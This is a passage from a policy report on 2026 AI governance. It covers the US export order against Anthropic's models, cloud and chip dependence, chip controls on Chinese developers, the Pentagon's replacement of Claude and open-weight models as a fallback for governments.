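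OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited release. The company called this a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The government made the request after two White House offices raised concerns, and the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). DW reported that the delay ended in July.

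Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would need to go through the administration. Another person predicted that "companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI's decision is only moderate evidence that the threat worked, because the company was helping to design a process for future releases and may have been willing to cooperate anyway.

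On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that neither model still needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

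Lutnick got a change to a model's filters and a set of commitments in 18 days, while Hegseth had failed for months to get Anthropic to drop two contract terms. Their demands partly explain the difference, because Anthropic had refused Hegseth on grounds of conscience but already supported government testing before release. Lutnick's order also stopped Anthropic from selling its best product to anyone, a much more immediate loss than a Pentagon contract.

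### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One was a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

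Neither ground fits the order well. Chinese military intelligence could be interested in a model that is very good at hacking, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry had some factual basis. But the order also covered a Canadian paralegal and a British hospital. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The section on emerging technologies refers to public notice and consultation between agencies, and the four House members asked Lutnick whether he had skipped both.

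The bigger question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, their question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on those servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that letting a foreign customer use software over a network is not an export, provided that the company hands over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would hardly need it if the department already had the power.

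Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless thought the government had a plausible case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on all access to it. The weights are clearly technology, but ordinary users never receive them. Users abroad do receive the answers, and an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a hacking tool that is itself under export control.

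That argument might justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick had blocked the models altogether, even for harmless uses such as translating a recipe. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

The government could also argue that access to a model gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train an imitation on the model's answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't treat ordinary software this way. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The bureau has also said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

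This is a good answer, but it is weaker if imitating a model is easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities in this way. The government's case seems strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers who handle the weights, and weak when applied to customers who only type questions.

Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under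 export law, and that a model's answers might be "informational materials", which another statute protects from government control.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal. The withdrawal lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The department could therefore send another developer a similar letter without a judgment against it. That developer might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because even a quick lawsuit could take longer than the 18 days this order lasted.

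### What the order stopped, and for whom

The order was the fastest use of government power in the disputes of 2026. Anthropic's models were offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. The Pentagon needed more than six months to remove Claude from its own systems. The June order worked quickly because Anthropic and its cloud partners hosted the models. Such an order would be useless against an open-weight model that had already been released.

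Acting so quickly also harmed people the government had no reason to stop. American companies lost access to Fable along with everyone else, and trusted partners lost access to Mythos, which they were using to repair their software. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

An IAPP analysis argues that officials ordered the shutdown to deal with a security problem and used export law because it was the only tool immediately available. It rejects the view of some Europeans that the shutdown was a deliberate show of power over them. The analysis seems right, since an order aimed at Europe would have made little sense if it also cut off California. But American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June, when a licence was no longer needed, Anthropic was still coordinating with the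 government on giving it to international partners. Officials evidently kept some influence over who got the model after the legal requirement ended.

A future order might spare Americans. Anthropic shut down its domestic service only because it could not tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to work out which of their foreign employees could reach such models, including through other software that automatically sends requests to the models. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, the government will be able to cut off foreigners with much less harm to the American economy, and dependent states will have more reason to fear another order.

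Export law still gives the government only part of the power it would need to control releases. A developer that employed only Americans and sold only to Americans could ignore an order like Lutnick's, though no frontier developer works that way. Nor can the government use export law to make a developer build or supply anything. The government also relied on private companies to tell it when to act. It had examined Fable before the launch without objecting, then changed its mind within a day of hearing from Amazon and the others. The think tank CEPA focuses its criticism on this reversal, which left developers with little idea of what it would take to pass a government review.

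### A voluntary review or a power to block

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much gentler process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

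The agencies had until 1 August to set up the voluntary process, so it did not exist when Amazon raised the alarm. It also would not have let officials stop Fable, because the president's order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick nevertheless imposed a licence ten days later, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for going beyond its own order. The licence did not strictly contradict the order, which left departments' existing legal powers intact. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary process now has to consider what might happen if it declines.

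On 10 June, just before it received the letter, Anthropic published a proposal for Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. They would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei also asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

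Officials could still have blocked Fable under such a law, since cyberattacks are on the list. But they would have had to show a catastrophic risk and take account of independent tests, and a narrow jailbreak that other models could match would probably not have met that standard. The law would also let the government stop a dangerous model for both American and foreign users, without having to argue that a conversation is an export.

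Some people distrust any proposal of this kind from a leading developer. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation, and large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones. The financial thresholds partly address this objection by exempting small developers, but a company just above them would still bear a heavier burden than Anthropic.

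By then Congress had its own draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would freeze state AI laws for three years (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). It would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had examined Fable's safeguards, a firm legal basis and $100 million a year, IAPP reports. A better-funded centre might have told Lutnick sooner how serious Amazon's finding was. Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

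Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also came close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, as relayed by Newsquawk. If the sources are right, Anthropic has had more influence over the rules Congress might write than it had over Lutnick's order.

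## Who controls the computing power

Amazon, whose warning helped bring about the June shutdown of Fable, also hosts Anthropic's models on its own machines. The owner of the machines could in principle stop a model by switching them off, without any export order. How much control this gives the owner depends on what the developer uses the machines for, what the contract says and whether anyone else has spare machines.

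### Chips for training and chips for running

A developer needs chips first to train a model and then to run it for customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large part of a company's computing power. Researchers also use many chips on experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half to run models.

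If a developer loses chips during training, its next model arrives late, but its customers may notice nothing for months. The developer saves copies of the partly trained weights as it goes, so it can resume on other machines. Losing the chips that run a finished model affects customers immediately, because the developer has to slow the service, ration it or turn people away.

Anthropic went through a mild version of this in early 2026, caused by demand rather than a supplier's decision. It had planned for tenfold growth, but Dario Amodei said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic began deducting more from subscribers' allowances for the same usage during the busiest hours.

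A developer short of chips can pause experiments to keep serving customers, or cut back service to keep experimenting, but only within limits. Some machines suit one job better than the other. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the mix of chip types in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis made it a poor place to train Grok, yet Anthropic can use it to run Claude. Other chips are outside the developer's control. When a cloud company sells a developer's model as part of its own service, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

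### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting each fleet into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. According to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. These are its estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
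|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. Other customers were already using many of the rest. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

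OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the largest fleets outside those five companies, own very little of the computing power they use. Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it has filed to go public. It had signed for about $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure by its amended filing of 2 November, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for at least $276.2 billion of that, or 31%. The best available total for OpenAI is a newsletter's figure of $750 billion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), which may not include the same things.

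Anthropic's four largest named cloud suppliers have given it very different terms. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists these terms from the first version of the filing, which put Google's minimum at about $114.5 billion. The table uses the higher Google figure that Sean reports from the amended version.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
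| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only over a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | The same, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

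Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It expects to depend less on these companies over time by arranging dedicated data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, but it will lease those too. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In the first half of 2026, it spent just $482 million on its own property and equipment (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

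Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's shareholders, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that they learn things about its business that could help them compete with it. Amazon's part in the Fable affair suggests a further risk. Amazon influenced what happened to Anthropic's best model by telling officials what it had found, without interfering with Anthropic's computing power.

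Google and Amazon can also put pressure on Anthropic through money they have yet to pay. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Neither can simply outvote the founders, because the preferred shares they bought this year carry no votes and the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99% unless they waive the limits.

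Even companies that own many AI chips sometimes rent more from others. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If Google, which perhaps owns more chips than any other company, needs a rival's chips, then a developer looking for a new supplier at short notice will have trouble finding one.

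### What a supplier could cut off

Google, Amazon or Microsoft would lose a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off without a contractual reason. That would presumably be a serious breach, which would free Anthropic from its minimum payments and probably entitle it to damages. Amazon would risk $110 billion, about 19% of its cloud business's order backlog at the end of September. It would also harm a company in which it owns shares.

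Late delivery is a less visible danger. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24%, are in arrangements that someone can terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, sites or permits. Microsoft has told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other firms is arriving later than planned. A supplier that wanted to prioritize its own products could let a rival's order run late and blame the builders, and the rival would struggle to prove otherwise.

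SpaceX has the clearest right to leave. It can end its two agreements on 90 days' notice, without giving a reason, once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. It could therefore take back capacity around the beginning of April at the earliest under one agreement and around the end of May under the other. Elon Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea and that "we might need it back at some point", though he also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

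Musk has also claimed a more unusual right. The day after the deal became public, he wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement did not contain the condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract did. If the contract doesn't contain it, Musk lacks the right he claimed, though the 90-day clause would still give him most of the same power.

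There is no public record of a cloud company cutting off a frontier developer in a dispute, and SpaceX has strong reasons not to be the first. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion. In November Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts of capacity from SpaceX (Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*). By comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Musk is unlikely to cut off such a large customer unless he comes to think that xAI can earn more with the chips or that beating Anthropic matters more than the revenue.

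### How long a move would take

Copying a model's weights to another company's machines is easy, but chips from different makers need different software, and a developer that has only used one kind may need months to adapt. Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If one supplier dropped out, Anthropic would have to ration access to Claude but would not have to shut it down.

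Finding enough machines is harder. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the SpaceX capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion over the 90-day notice period. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter. It would therefore have three months to replace capacity that costs nearly as much as everything it used in that quarter. The SpaceX capacity is a smaller share of Anthropic's computing than these costs suggest because, according to the filing, short-term capacity costs much more than long-term capacity.

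Three months can be enough if a finished data center is available. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month of announcing the deal, because SpaceX had already moved its own training elsewhere. If each chip counts as one H100, which is probably an underestimate, the deal added about 18% to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Capacity that isn't built yet takes far longer. The extra Google chips Anthropic has agreed to buy will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

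### US chip controls and Chinese developers

A government can cut off computing power by controlling chip sales, as the United States has done to Chinese developers for years. In January 2026, US officials relaxed the rules on direct sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the chips carry a 25% tariff and a cap on volume.

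Officials became stricter about who uses chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that an exporter applying under the January rule has to list any remote users that are in China or six other countries, or have parent companies there. In May the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement in place since 2023 (Greenberg Traurig).

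That left a large gap. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet without breaking the rules, because neither the chips nor their owner was Chinese. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the licence applies to the chips, the government may not have to argue that using a computer over a network is an export. That argument is the weak point in its order against Anthropic.

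The best evidence of what the rule might do concerns Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Unnamed sources told reporters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). This is a worst-case forecast, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Still, a delay that long would be a substantial setback, because models fall behind the frontier quickly and Moonshot would fall much further behind between releases.

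Earlier controls slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Nobody can say how much of that gap comes from a lack of chips.

Smuggling is one way around the export controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. Remote use of chips is also easy to disguise, because a Chinese developer can rent them through a company registered in another country,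 and a data centre's owner may not closely check a customer who pays on time.

### Slowing a developer or stopping a service

Chip controls work slowly because a developer can keep using the chips and finished models it already has. Where a model's weights are public, as with many Chinese models, anyone else with a copy can keep using it too. A ban on new chips would not affect a military operation next week, but it could greatly affect which country has the better model in two years.

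Cutting off the machines that run a model takes effect within hours. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June took less than five hours, and a data centre's owner could disconnect a tenant at least as quickly if it were willing to break its contract. A supplier that keeps to a 90-day notice period gives the developer time to move its most important customers, probably including governments, to other machines, while the rest face rationing.

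Chinese developers can thus lose rented chips abroad more easily than chips at home. A developer that rents in Malaysia can lose access as soon as the owner closes the account, whereas the US government cannot cut off chips that have reached China, lawfully or otherwise. By allowing more direct sales in January, it gave up some of the faster kind of control over Chinese developers while keeping the slower kind.

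Belfield proposed applying chip controls to domestic developers. A government could require a company to accept oversight before acquiring the huge number of chips needed for frontier training. Chips are practical to regulate because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But the government would still be controlling privately owned machines rather than having its own.

### Computing that governments own

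Governments own some very large computers. At the end of 2025 the US Department of Energy had three of the world's fastest computers for scientific work: El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI, which the government paid for and the University of Bristol runs. The following totals come from applying Epoch AI's method to the chip makers' published peak rates.

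| Machine | Chips | Rate relative to one H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 44,100 |
| Aurora (US) | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 0.85 | 54,200 |
| Frontier (US) | 37,888 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 7,200 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 5,400 |

The American machines total 105,500 H100-equivalents (44,100 + 54,200 + 7,200). OpenAI was using about 1,743,000 at the same date, which is about 16.5 times as much, or twelve times as much at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's 1,743,000 was also about 320 times Isambard-AI's 5,400.

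The comparison leaves out smaller public machines and any secret ones, and the intelligence agencies may have a good deal of computing power. But it overstates how useful the included machines are for AI. The three American machines were designed mainly for physics, which needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, and El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

These machines could run a finished model for a large number of officials if the government had the weights. Their capacity to train new models is more limited. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. On that basis, the three American machines might manage a few such training runs at once if they did nothing else, but a model of that size is now far behind the frontier.

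In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so Solstice would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s. That is roughly twice that of the department's three existing machines combined, but only 13% of what OpenAI was using that December. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two previous years. The department is building Solstice with Oracle, one of the five companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power.

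## Whether a government can do without a particular developer

The US government cannot train a frontier model on its own machines, so if it leaves one developer, it must switch to another or accept a worse model. Most other governments have fewer choices. When two parties threaten to end a relationship, the one that would lose less usually has more bargaining power. A government would have to go without some work until a replacement is running, accept any drop in quality afterwards, and pay for the move. A developer would lose the government's revenue, unless it could sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

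These losses change quickly. A ministry that has already tested a second model can leave the first far more easily than one that hasn't, and a developer becomes hard to leave when it releases a much better model than its rivals. A party in a strong bargaining position may still not get what it wants. Hegseth showed that the Pentagon could do without Claude, but he never got Claude without Anthropic's two limits.

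### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). A 180-day limit counted from that day ran out on 26 August. On 10 September, day 195, Emil Michael said the move was about 90% complete. On 5 October, day 220, an official said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Spanish technology site Genbeta, citing the BBC. Counting instead from the formal order to Pentagon offices in early March, the removal was about a month late.

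The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

Accounts conflict over whether Maven, the intelligence platform, has moved off Claude. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven in late September, and that the military was still using it for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to make the move look easy, while most of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some had left the department. Both accounts could be roughly right if Maven's main functions moved early and a few tools built on Claude remained.

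The six months began the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the Pentagon was replacing one of its main AI tools during a war. It could do this because Claude kept running. Anthropic could not reach the installed copies, and Dario Amodei said it was a priority that troops should not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations". Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported his statement. An orderly replacement therefore took seven months. An army that lost a hosted model on the first day of a war would have to fit a rival's model into its systems while fighting without it.

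It is hard to say how much users lost, because the accounts differ and neither includes measurements. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". The BBC's sources called Claude fundamental for processing large amounts of information. The loss was probably tolerable for most work, since the Pentagon extended the deadline by only a few weeks.

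Changing supplier did not entirely free the Pentagon from limits on surveillance, since OpenAI soon added some of its own, as Scientific American noted.

### Why agencies still wanted Mythos

The Pentagon had several substitutes for Claude as an analyst's assistant, but officials evidently thought nothing else was as good as Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April, agencies across the government were "clamoring" for Mythos, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and many officials outside the Pentagon thought the feud was doing more harm than good.

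The White House was slower to act than the agencies wanted. In April its budget office denied that it was giving agencies access to Mythos, although the government's chief information officer had written of "potentially releasing a modified version of the model", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). CISA, which defends civilian government networks, got full access to the preview version around 10 June but no clear rules for using it, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The lack of guidance frustrated technology chiefs at other agencies, who were under pressure to defend their own networks, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

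The June export order then cut off parts of the National Security Agency from Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency had been pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic's models.

Using a slightly worse model does more harm in cybersecurity than in office work. An analyst can wait a little longer for a rival's model to summarise a report, but a defender whose model misses a flaw that an attacker's model finds may lose control of the network. A developer's lead in cybersecurity may not last, though. By late June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, officials were already worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's bargaining power over Mythos was probably greatest in April and declined as its rivals improved.

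### Several developers instead of one

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should buy several models, because the leading model changes so often. Having several suppliers also helps the Pentagon if one refuses, since it can move the work to a model it has already tested. This works best when the suppliers fail or refuse at different times and for different reasons.

American frontier developers compete for the same chips and many of the same researchers, and they rent from an overlapping group of cloud companies. Their staff and customers can also object to the same uses, as OpenAI found in March. If every leading developer refused to help with a particular kind of surveillance, three contracts would help the Pentagon no more than one.

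Each exclusion also leaves the government with fewer substitutes. Four frontier developers had agreements with the Pentagon by the end of July 2025, and removing Anthropic left Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could probably manage if it excluded a second developer, but excluding a third would leave it reliant on a single model again, which Michael had called a mistake. The remaining developers gain a little more power each time, so the threat of exclusion is strongest the first time the government uses it.

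### A second supplier for a dependent state

Dependent states can also buy from several developers, but most of the sellers are subject to American law. In June a foreign ministry with contracts for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models could have been without either. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the US government had approved. The ministry would still have had older models, so it could have kept working, though less well.

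Buying the same model through two cloud companies gives no protection against such an order. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers on the major cloud platforms lost access to Anthropic's models at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the developer. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. In practice, a supplier in a different producer state would be Chinese. Few American allies would send confidential questions to a data centre in China, so for sensitive work the reserve model matters more than the second supplier.

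### Open-weight models run at home

A government that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines has custody of that copy, and neither the developer nor a foreign state can switch it off. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights are the best instrument of sovereign control because a supplier cannot take them back. He also wrote in March that open models performed as well as commercial ones on most tasks.

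He is right about control, but in tests in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not match the best closed models on cyber tasks. In one of the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that much help from them.

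The gap has since changed. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor. It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a state that relies on this model also relies on Moonshot, a Chinese company, to judge which skills to leave out.

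The best open-weight models remain some months behind the best closed ones. METR estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 55% as long. Such a model is good enough for a great deal of government work. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting security logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code among the jobs that don't need a frontier model.

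A government can download Kimi K3 for free, but it has to pay for the machines to run it. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so holding them would take at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $1.9–3.2 million. A government with $50 million to spend could run between 15 and 26 copies, before paying for staff and electricity.

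Politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In July, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association writing on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies asked officials not to restrict publication itself. It distinguished a service that a Chinese company operates remotely from published weights that an American company runs in the United States. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had commercial interests, since open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic but create demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud.

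An American ban could not erase a copy of a model's weights stored in Paris or Nairobi, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and to own enough machines to run them.

A government that has stored a copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next version. China could forbid future releases, and Chinese companies can stop publishing on their own. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The American rule that took effect the same month may also slow Moonshot by preventing it from renting chips abroad. That would weaken the fallback available to American allies as well as America's rival.

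### Training a national or regional model

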